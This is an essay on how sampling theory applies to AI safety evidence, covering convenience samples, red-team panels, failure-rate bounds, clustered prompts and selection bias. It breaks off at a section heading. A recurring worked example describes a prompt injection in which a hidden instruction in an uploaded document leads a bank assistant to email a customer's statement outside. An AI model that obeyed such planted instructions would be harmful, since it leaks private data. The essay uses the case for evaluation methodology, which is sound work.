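# Weighing convenience samples as evidence about AI safety

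## Convenience samples and the safety claims drawn from them

A convenience sample is a group of people, conversations or events that somebody studies because they were easy to reach. University psychologists question their own students for this reason. AI companies similarly have their staff try a new model, hire testers to attack it, and read the records of a product they already run. They use what they find to make safety claims, which are statements about whether, or how often, a system does some specified harmful thing, such as leaking private data or helping a user make a poison. Survey sampling theory is the branch of statistics that deals with reasoning from a part to a whole. Its founders had households and farms in mind, but the reasoning applies to any collection of units that can be defined and counted, including conversations with a chatbot.

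### The basic terms

Suppose a head teacher wants to know how many of the 800 pupils at her school come to class without breakfast. The 800 pupils are the *target population*, all the units that the claim is about, and each pupil is one *unit*. She could have a computer pick 100 names at random from the enrolment register. The register is then her *sampling frame*, the list or stream of units from which she draws, and the 100 pupils are a *probability sample*, because every unit of the population had a known, nonzero chance of selection, here one in eight. She could instead question the pupils queuing at the canteen at eight in the morning. The queue is then the frame, and hunger is the main part of the *selection mechanism*, the process that determines which units enter the sample. The queue is a *convenience sample*, and nobody can work out what chance a given pupil had of being in it,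 though a pupil who had eaten at home clearly had very little.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, explain that the chances of selection in a probability sample can differ as long as they are known, since the statistician can then use them to weight the results. If the head teacher questions every final-year pupil and a random tenth of the others, she can get a fair estimate for the school by counting each sampled pupil from the other years ten times.

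In another invented case, this time about AI, a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The target population is every conversation that customers will have with the chatbot in the year after launch. The frame is the set of conversations that 300 employees had with it in the month before. The selection mechanism is a mixture of employment, curiosity and free time. This case has two complications that the school did not. First, the failure rate depends on the unit counted. If one message in 200 contains dangerous advice and failures are independent, then nearly 5% of ten-message conversations contain some. Second, the target population lies in the future, so nobody can sample from it at random, and any sample that a developer takes before release is a convenience sample of the conversations that come after.

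A sample can differ from its population through sampling error or selection bias. *Sampling error* comes from chance in which units are drawn. In a simple random sample of n units, the 95% margin of error for a share p is roughly 2√(p(1−p)/n), so a sample four times as large has half the margin. *Selection bias* arises when entering the sample is related to the outcome measured. *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) describes it as a systematic distortion that the selection process itself creates. In the paper's formula for total error, the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome multiplies the other terms. A larger sample does not remove this bias unless it includes most of the population.

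Suppose the invented chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of customers' conversations but only 0.5% of employees' conversations, because employees know how to phrase a question. After 1,000 employee conversations, the company reports a rate of about 0.5%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. After 100,000, it reports 0.5%, give or take 0.04 points. The extra 99,000 conversations cut the sampling error to about a tenth but leave the selection bias unchanged, so the company is now very sure of a figure that is a quarter of the true rate for customers.

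### Neyman's argument for random selection

Statisticians took some time to agree that a sample could represent a population, and longer to agree on how to choose one. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær presented the idea to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, some of his colleagues thought it dangerous, as Chasalow and Levy recount. By 1926 the Institute had accepted the idea, and its report that year endorsed both random selection and purposive selection, in which an expert picks groups of units so that the sample matches the population on characteristics already known.

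Jerzy Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that random sampling and purposive selection were not equally good. His main example was a sample from the 1921 Italian census. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose which census sheets to keep before the originals were destroyed. They kept those from 29 of the country's 214 districts, chosen so that the sample matched the national averages on seven characteristics. The sample did match on those seven, but its averages on other characteristics often differed from the national ones. The spread of values around the average matched even less well, including for some of the seven characteristics.

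The example matters for AI because of the theory behind it. A purposive sample gives the right answer only if the characteristics nobody matched on depend in a particular way on the matched ones, and the only way to test that assumption is to carry out the large enquiry that the sample was supposed to replace. Random selection requires no such assumption. Whatever the population looks like, the statistician can attach an interval to the result (Neyman proposed the name "confidence interval" in this same paper) and state how often such intervals will miss the true value. Neyman allowed that a purposive sample may turn out perfectly accurate, but he credited any such success to the investigator's intuition and good luck. For general use he advised stratified random sampling, which divides the population into strata and draws at random within each. A survey of Polish workers had just used this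 method on his recommendation, drawing 1,621 small districts from 123,383 in 113 strata.

A developer who assembles a test group with the same mix of ages and countries as its customers is repeating what Gini and Galvani did. Nobody knows whether the group also matches the customers in how often they paste confidential files into a chatbot.

According to the survey statistician Graham Kalton, the 1934 paper shifted the field strongly towards probability sampling, which most national statistical offices adopted for their major surveys. He adds that the field has been shifting back in recent years. Probability samples have become more expensive and less perfect, researchers can collect very large samples quickly and cheaply online, and statisticians have better methods for adjusting those samples afterwards.

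### The Literary Digest poll

Two years after Neyman's paper, an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, ran a poll that statistics teachers have used as an example ever since. The magazine had correctly predicted the winner of the presidential elections of 1920, 1924, 1928 and 1932 by mailing out ballots and counting the replies. In 1936 it mailed about 10 million ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registration lists, and nearly 2.4 million people replied. The final tally, in The Literary Digest's *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), put the Republican Alf Landon well ahead of President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine was proud that its figures were "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

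Those counts give Roosevelt 42.9% of the two-party vote, but he won 62.5%. The poll's error of 19.6 percentage points was nearly 300 times the margin of error for a simple random sample of 2.27 million voters, which is about 0.07 points.

*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes most of the poll's error to people who did not reply. The usual explanation blames the mailing list, because people with telephones and cars during the Depression were well off and voted Republican. Lusinchi used a Gallup survey from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot, whether they returned it and how they had voted. After reweighting the answers, he found that owners of a car or a telephone, taken together, had favoured Roosevelt, as had 56.6% of the people on the mailing list. He calculated that the list accounts for 5.9 points of the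 error (62.5 less 56.6) and nonresponse for the other 13.7 (56.6 less 42.9). Nearly a third of the Landon supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

That split is shaky. An earlier rough calculation by the political scientist Peverill Squire, from the same Gallup data, gave the list more weight than non-response, 11 points to 7. The data come from 764 people who remembered getting a ballot six months earlier, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%. Both accounts still attribute the error to selection, which had two stages. People had to be on the list, and then they had to reply. AI evidence usually involves the same two stages. A person must first have access to the system, and then must answer the survey, accept the contract or leave logging switched on.

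According to the magazine's own article, its editors noticed in 1932 that large bodies of Democratic voters in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were not returning their ballots. They correctly expected Roosevelt to win both states despite their own figures. In 1936 they suspected a similar bias, this time towards Landon, in the figures for the same two states, but decided to trust them. Their record was good, but a good record with a convenience sample is weak reassurance because the link between who replies and what they think can change from one election to the next, or from one AI model to the next.

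*Representation*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik's textbook on social research in the digital age, concludes from the poll that a large haphazard sample does not guarantee a good estimate, and that anyone who uses one has to account for how the data were collected. This is a narrower lesson than the one people often draw, that samples without random selection are worthless.

### Three kinds of evidence

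An *internal user study* is a survey or trial that a developer runs on its own staff or on users it recruited. A survey might ask engineers whether a coding assistant has ever deleted files against their wishes. A trial might have volunteers do a task with and without the system to measure *uplift*, the improvement in performance from using it. Participants are people who have access to the system and are willing to answer. Staff tend to know the product's quirks, have technical training and have some stake in its success. Colleagues who gave up on the tool after a bad week may not respond. Developers rely on such people mainly for secrecy, because they want few outsiders near a model before release, and their employees already work on site and are bound to confidentiality.

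A *red-team panel* is a group of people who deliberately try to make the system fail. Typically the testers receive a list of things the model must not do and try one prompt after another until it does them. Reporting on its December 2024 workshop on AI testing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) observes that developers choose the panel and its scenarios based on the harms they predict. A harm that nobody predicted may therefore go untested. The panel may also resemble neither ordinary users nor the highly skilled attackers the developer fears. Scarce expertise shapes the choice of panel more than anything else, because few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, and fewer still have two weeks free. Results usually count attempts rather than people, and since one person makes many attempts, a panel can look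 much bigger than it is.

The third kind, the *single-deployment log*, is the recorded use of one product over one period. It can hold millions of conversations and is nearly a census of that product's use in that period, though some conversations are never stored, for instance because a business customer's contract or a user's privacy setting forbids it. If an analyst draws 5,000 conversations from the log at random, they are a probability sample of the log, but they are a convenience sample for any claim about a different product or about the same product after an update. Privacy also explains the reliance on a single log. A developer can read its own records under its terms of service but cannot easily get a rival's, and outside researchers may get none.

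Time and money influence all of these choices. Staff are already on the payroll and logs accumulate automatically, whereas a random sample of the public would take months to recruit and would need access to a product that may not be released yet. Relying on a convenience sample doesn't make developers careless, since it is often the only sample they can get before they must decide. Readers outside the company are worse off because they may not be told how the sample was selected. Companies withhold details of their testing to protect proprietary data and to avoid helping attackers. CSET finds these reasons understandable, but participants from every background at its workshop wanted more openness.

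### What "representative" means

Reports on AI systems often call a sample representative without explaining the term. In two 1979 papers, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted its uses into six, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) list with examples from machine learning in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. The term can be praise for the data, with no reasoning behind it. It can mean that no selective force was at work, that the sample is a miniature of the population with the same proportions, that its members are typical or ideal cases, or that it covers the population, with at least one unit from every relevant part. It can also be a placeholder for a method that the writer specifies later. People still use the term as praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions about time, whose creators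 claim that it represents all possible information of that sort because they took it from large Wikipedia passages.

These meanings can conflict. Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, imagine a Portuguese hate speech detector that has to work wherever people speak the language. A random sample of Portuguese web text would consist overwhelmingly of ordinary Brazilian text. It would include too little text from Angola or Mozambique to show whether the detector works there, and it could easily miss a word such as "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. Coverage is the better aim for finding where the detector fails, but it overrepresents rare cases, so it is the wrong aim for estimating how often the detector fails in use.

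From here on, "representative" has Neyman's meaning, which is close to the absence of selective forces but stricter. He applied the word to the sampling method rather than the sample. A sample is representative of a target population if the way it was obtained lets us state how accurate the estimate is, whatever the population's unknown features. In practice, this means a probability sample. Correcting a convenience sample may work well enough to allow the same kind of statement, but the case then rests on assumptions that need to be defended.

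### Four kinds of claim

Whether a safety claim requires a representative sample depends on its content. Suppose a bank is about to release an assistant that reads customers' documents and can send email. The bank hires 30 testers, who make 1,200 attempts in two weeks to get data out of the assistant. In 36 attempts, the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in an uploaded document and emails the customer's account statement to an outside address. The bank's engineers repeat one of the 36, and the assistant sends the statement again. The bank could word this finding as any of four claims, some of which would need follow-up tests.

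| Kind of claim | The finding in that form | Is a representative sample necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | "A hidden instruction can make the assistant mail out a customer's statement." | No |
| It happens at a given rate | "The assistant does this in 3% of sessions." | Yes |
| One system or condition is worse than another | "The old version does this more often than the new one." | Not for the testers' own attempts, if chance decided which version each attempt met; for customers' sessions, yes, or an argument in its place |
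| A failure is absent, or rarer than a threshold | "Since the repair the assistant no longer does this", or "does it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions." | Yes, and a large one for the threshold; no sample proves strict absence |

One reproduced failure proves the first claim, whatever the sample. It doesn't matter that the testers were paid to break the assistant, that they were friends of the security chief, or that the other 1,164 attempts were unsuccessful. The lopsided selection is an advantage, because 30 customers picked at random might upload documents for a year without encountering a hidden instruction. The bank does have to check that the failure was genuine and that the testers had the version customers will get. If the safety filters had been switched off, the claim would hold for the assistant without its filters, and someone would have to show separately that it holds with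 them.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because 3% (36 out of 1,200) is the success rate of attempts by these 30 people, and the claim is about sessions. Suppose that one customer document in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction, that each session involves one document, and that the assistant obeys 3% of the hidden instructions. The failure rate is then 3 sessions in a million. If real criminals write better instructions than the testers and succeed in 30% of cases, it is 30 in a million. So the panel's 3% is far too high as a rate for all sessions, and could be ten times too low as a rate for sessions under attack. Unless the claim specifies a target population, we can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low.

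Slips of this sort are common in published tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. They found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of prompts that a model passes or fails. Many benchmarks then present that share as the probability of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers recommend calling it an "observed frequency" and suggest multiplying it by how common such prompts are in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the AI company Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm, and such prompts make up about 5 in 10,000 in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Multiplying the 2.2% failure rate by that frequency gives roughly one failure in 100,000 conversation turns. This estimate still depends on how both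 samples were selected, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones and that people who donate their conversations resemble other users.

Convenience samples are more useful for comparisons. Suppose the bank has an old and a new version of its assistant and randomly assigns each attempt to one of them. The testers' skills and habits are then spread evenly across the two versions, apart from chance, so a clear difference in failures reflects a difference between the versions, at least for attempts of this kind. If last year's panel tested the old version and this year's panel tested the new one, the failure counts alone can't show how much of the difference comes from the versions and how much from the panels.

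Even with the coin, the result may not hold for attacks on customers. Suppose the old version fails on 3% of hidden instructions in any language, while the new one fails on 1% of those in English and 9% of those in other languages. The panel writes 95% of its documents in English, so the new version fails on 1.4% of the panel's attempts and looks about twice as safe as the old one. If only 60% of the attacks on customers are in English, the new version fails on 4.2% of them, compared with 3% for the old one. A result has *external validity* if it holds for people, settings or systems other than those studied, and random assignment does nothing to ensure this. A representative sample of attacks would settle the question. Without one, the bank would need to give reasons for thinking that the versions rank the same way in other languages as in English.

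The fourth claim is usually the one a developer most wants to make, and a convenience sample supports it least. Suppose the engineers repair the assistant, the same 30 testers make another 1,200 attempts, and none succeeds. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. The empty result shows that the repair stops the tricks these testers know. It is also some evidence that the flaw is gone, and its strength depends on how likely the panel would have been to succeed if the flaw were still there. Statisticians express that strength as a likelihood ratio.

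Read strictly, "The assistant no longer does this" is a claim about every document that anyone might ever write. No sample, random or otherwise, can establish that. Neyman granted that only an exhaustive enquiry gives absolutely true results, and an enquiry can't be exhaustive when the set of possible documents has no limit. The version with a threshold claims only that the failure rate is below some limit, which a sample of sessions can in principle support. The sample would have to be representative, for the same reason as with the 3%, and it would also have to be large. In 1,200 randomly drawn sessions, the expected number of failures is 0.12 if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and 0.24 if it is double that, so the bank would most probably see none in either case.

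## What a count of failures could show if the sample were random

Suppose the 1,200 clean attempts on the bank's repaired assistant had been 1,200 sessions picked at random from everything customers do with it. The bank could then work out how high the failure rate might still be from the number of sessions and failures alone. This is a sensible first calculation for any claim about a rate, because it is quick and can show that there is no need to find out who the testers were. Selection bias adds to the uncertainty due to chance, so a count that is too small to support the claim under random sampling is also too small when it comes from a convenience sample. If the count is large enough, the bank still has to address the harder questions about selection.

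### No failures in n trials

A system with failure rate p passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, it passes all 520 trials in a run with probability 0.999^520, or 59%, so a run with no failures would not be surprising. If it fails once in 100 trials, the probability is only 0.5%.

When a random sample of n cases contains no failures, the usual upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which that result would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse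 events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about a complication rate of zero. For a surgeon who has operated on 60 patients without a death, the rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the risk of death.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%, or 1 in 701. Both bounds appear in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, and the formula above reproduces them. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual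 size at 100 to 500 prompts and cites evaluations that used as few as 40, for which the bound with no failures is 7.2%.

Even if the bank had chosen its testers at random, 1,200 clean sessions would be too few to support its claim of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. They would give an upper bound of 0.25%, which is 25 times as high. Supporting the claim would take 29,956 clean sessions.

### Exact intervals and the meaning of 95%

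When some trials fail, the general tool is the *exact interval*, or Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful outputs. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures in n trials would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. One failure in 520 trials gives an interval from about 1 in 20,500 to 1 in 94, so a single failure is a very poor guide to how often the system fails.

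These limits put 2.5% in each tail, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% in one. With no failures in 520 trials, the two-sided upper limit is 0.71% instead of 0.57%. Either is legitimate, but a developer should state which one it is reporting.

The 95% means that if many developers each ran a test of a fixed size and calculated a bound this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rates. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the bound for a tool that flags AI-written text, calculates that a bound below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials with no errors. It also cautions that the bound is neither a probability that the rate is low nor a prediction that no errors will occur.

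Fixing the sample size in advance is important. Suppose a team tests a chatbot that fails in 1% of trials. After each failure, the team makes a repair that has no effect and restarts the count, stopping once it has 520 trials in a row without a failure. This takes about 18,500 trials on average, which an automated test can run over a weekend. The team then reports an upper bound of 0.57%, although the true failure rate is still 1%.

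Testing for many kinds of failure creates a similar problem. Suppose a model fails on 3% of prompts in each of 20 categories of harm, and each category is tested with 100 prompts. Each category has a 4.8% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 62% chance that at least one will show none. A developer that publishes a 3% bound for whichever categories showed no failures will often be wrong. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) makes the general point that bounds on many unobserved failures have to allow for their number. One crude way to do this is to divide the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the bound for a category with no failures from 3.0% to 5.8%.

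Bounds can also be too cautious. Suppose a filter misses none of 300 attacks and the model behind it obeys none of 300. If the two fail independently, multiplying their 1% bounds gives a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate at which both fail. But if both rates were 1%, the chance of two clean results would be only 0.25%, so the product is far more cautious than a 95% bound should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this as compounded pessimism and recommends against using the rule of three in such combinations.

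### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

A *likelihood ratio* measures how far a clean result should shift belief between two particular rates, which an upper bound does not. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a chatbot responds harmfully to either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The probability of seeing no harmful responses to 520 randomly sampled prompts is 0.594 at the higher rate and 0.771 at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77, which is close to 1, the value that would be no evidence at all. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

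The strength of the evidence from a clean run depends heavily on which failure rates are compared. The same run is 143 times as probable at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 100, so it is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100. Kaur calculates how many clean prompts would increase the odds of the lower of two rates against the higher one tenfold. It takes 458 prompts for 1 in 200 against 1 in 100, 4,602 for 1 in 2,000 against 1 in 1,000, and 46,049 for 1 in 20,000 against 1 in 10,000. Whether a tenfold increase is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong decision.

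Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, on a given testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials and the higher of two such rates is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a result with no failures can't even halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Kaur suggests that developers stop enlarging benchmarks for harms this rare and look for other kinds of evidence. The ceiling is less restrictive for skilled attackers because they can make a hidden flaw much more likely to appear. However, a whole campaign may then count as one trial, and somebody has to measure how often such campaigns expose a known flaw.

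Kaur shows that a single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than no failures, depending on the rates being compared. When one rate is half the other, the two results carry equal weight if the higher rate is about 0.69/n, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2 and n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, this *crossing rate* is 1.33 in 1,000. Finding no failures is the stronger evidence when the higher rate is above the crossing rate, and a single failure is stronger when it is below. The factors in the table follow from the binomial formula.

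| Rates compared | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | Favours the lower rate 13.7 times | Favours the lower rate 6.8 times |
| 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate 1.7 times | Favours the higher rate 1.2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | Favours the lower rate 1.3 times | Favours the higher rate 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | Favours the lower rate 1.03 times | Favours the higher rate 1.95 times |

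In the top row, finding only one failure is evidence for the lower rate, because 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1 in 100 and between two and three at 1 in 200. This happens whenever the higher rate is more than twice the crossing rate, as it is in Kaur's headline example of 1%. In that example, zero failures is stronger evidence than one failure, but both results point towards safety. In the bottom row, zero failures is very weak evidence, while one failure almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. One failure can never more than double those odds, because it is at most twice as likely under a doubled rate.

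Recomputing Kaur's figures confirms them, and Kaur doesn't claim that the mathematics is new. The assumptions are easier to dispute, because comparing a rate with exactly half of it is only one possible choice, the rates are assumed rather than measured, and real prompts are rarely independent. The crossing also applies only to claims about rates, so one reproduced failure still proves that the failure can happen.

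Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more prompts than putting a bound on the rate of one, because chance affects both counts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, at the 5% significance level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

### Trials that resemble one another

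Test prompts often come in families, made by changing a few words in a template or by repeating the same prompt. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the rest, so the tenth refusal adds less information than the first. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in language models, one set of test prompts had 195 identifiers but only 75 distinct prompts after the researchers grouped the paraphrases.

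Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed several households in one village, because neighbours tend to be alike. The *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in the 1960s, is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size it is roughly 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and r is the correlation within clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that r is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

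Suppose each template produces 25 prompts and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the *effective sample size*, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and intervals are 1.84 times as wide. If there are no failures, the rule of three with 153 trials gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the failure rate. Kaur warns that this shortcut is rough, because the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate, gives about 1.2% for the same case, still about twice the 0.57% bound for independent prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that if r were 1, each template would count as a single trial. The 520 prompts would then amount to about 21 observations.

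Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 responses at 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407.

Asking an AI model to grade each response several times has the same limit. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge answers to reasoning questions ten times each. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation (r) between repeated judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More repetition adds little, because the effective number of judgments per item cannot exceed 1/r,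 which is 2 when r is 0.5.

Shared prompts are an advantage when comparing two models. If a developer gives both models the same prompts, comparing their results prompt by prompt removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. *Who Gets Named* compares models this way because a design effect would have corrected the comparisons in the wrong direction.

### The denominator in the Claude 2 test

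Calculating a bound requires knowing what the developer counted, and a published count can leave this unclear. For example, when Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the company had tried 328 harmful prompts and judged the response harmful in four cases. If the prompts are the trials, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

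According to Kaur, however, the model card (the document in which Anthropic described its testing) states that the model answered each prompt five times. That makes 1,640 responses, whereas the four is a count of prompts. If one harmful response in five was enough for a prompt to count, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. Kaur adds that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, so responses to the same prompt varied, and nobody can work out the number of harmful responses from the published count.

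Kaur considers the rate per response closer to what a deployment claim is about, because users receive responses. That is right for a user who asks once, but the rate per prompt is the better measure for an attacker who repeats the question after every refusal, at least if the attacker gives up after five tries.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude 2*, also reported that the new model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test on "a large representative set of harmful prompts". A twofold difference can come from very few failures. Suppose, using invented counts, that the older model had failed on eight of 328 prompts and the newer one on four. If the models were equally safe and each of the 12 failures was equally likely to come from either model, the newer one would have four or fewer of them 19% of the time.

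Kaur's preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers found only one harmful-response rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine gave the correlation between trials. On its Transparency Hub in 2026, Anthropic reports "about 4,100 simulated test sessions" for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which at least makes the unit clear. The rounding matters little because 3/4,050 and 3/4,150 are almost the same. The number of distinct scenarios matters far more. With 25 sessions per scenario and a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same scenario, the 4,100 sessions would provide about as much information as 1,200 independent ones.

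### The distribution behind the count

Even a large number of independent trials bounds the failure rate only for the distribution that the developer sampled. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's responses to one fixed prompt, so their interval can be sound for that prompt but doesn't apply to others. A random sample of benchmark prompts likewise bounds the failure rate only for the kind of prompts that the benchmark's makers wrote.

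Kaur shows with a simple argument how much failure rates can differ between testing and use. Suppose a model fails on every request of one kind and on no others. If that kind makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but half of all customers' requests, a test of 520 prompts will almost certainly find no failures, even though the model will fail half the time in use.

Applying the test result to deployment requires a *linking assumption*, a premise about how the distributions of requests in the two settings are related. One example, which would itself need justification, is that no kind of request is more than five times as common among customers as in the test. The failure rate in use could then be at most five times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% would become about 2.9%.

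Kaur tested whether benchmark prompts resemble real ones. The benchmarks were AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 400 prompts. The real prompts were 9,089 opening queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, first by the distinctive words that texts share and then with a neural network that represents their meaning as numbers. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the word measure and 0.19 by the neural measure, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either matches what users ask.

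These figures describe the wording and meaning of prompts, not failure rates, and a model might fail equally often on two sets of prompts that look nothing alike. Kaur also notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, so a benchmark of harmful requests is supposed to differ from it and could still be close to what real attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

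## How selection distorts the result, and by how much

The rule of three and the exact interval account only for chance. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the total error of a sample average, including the error from selection. The formula holds for every sample, random or not, and explains how a survey of millions can be less accurate than one of a few hundred people.

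### Meng's identity

Give each unit in the population two numbers. R is 1 if the unit is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. X is the outcome, which in a safety test is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. The average of R over the whole population is the sampled fraction, f. The average of X in the sample equals the population average of R × X divided by f, because multiplying by R removes every unit outside the sample. The error is therefore

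sample average − population average = [average of RX − (average of R) × (average of X)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and X. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, or √(p(1 − p)) for a failure rate p. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between being in the sample and having the outcome. Meng calls it the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if the sample has too many units with the outcome and negative if it has too few.

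Suppose 200 of the head teacher's 800 pupils come to school without breakfast, and 60 of them are among the 100 pupils in the canteen queue. The queue gives a rate of 60%, but the true rate is 25%, so the error is 35 percentage points. Here √((1 − f)/f) is 2.65, σ is 0.433 and ρ is 0.305, and their product is 0.35, which equals the error.

The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the units entered the sample, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. If a grader marks a harmful response as harmless, the formula doesn't account for the resulting error.

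Even in a simple random sample, chance produces some correlation ρ, typically about 1/√N for a population of N units. This correlation shrinks as the population grows, which is why 1,000 randomly chosen people can represent a country about as well as a town. Without random selection, ρ need not shrink. Meng shows that the error, measured in standard errors of a simple random sample of the same size, is ρ√(N − 1). For a given ρ, it therefore grows with the population, a result Meng calls the Law of Large Populations.

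### What a biased sample is worth

A simple random sample of m units from a much larger population has a typical squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of the sample in hand and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size ≈ σ²/error² ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

This effective sample size accounts for selection, whereas the one calculated from a design effect accounts for trials that resemble one another. By this measure, the 100 pupils in the queue are about as informative as one and a half pupils picked at random. The *Literary Digest*'s 2.27 million ballots, with an error of 19.6 points, were about as informative as six voters picked at random.

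Meng's example is the 2016 presidential election. In a large academic survey of American voters, the correlation between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng then imagined a sample of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, with the same correlation. Dividing f/(1 − f), or 0.0101, by 0.005² gives an effective sample size of about 400. If half the population supported Trump, the estimate of his support would be 2.5 points too low, while the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.07 points.

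The usual margin of error shrinks as a sample grows, even if the estimate gets no closer to the truth. Meng calls this the *big data paradox*: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A sample can overcome this problem if it covers nearly the whole population. With a correlation of 0.05, data on half the population are as accurate as a random sample of 400, however large the population is. Data on 80% are as accurate as a random sample of 1,600, and data on 99% as one of about 40,000. In a population of one million, a 5% random sample would have 50,000 units and be more accurate than all three.

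### A million logged conversations

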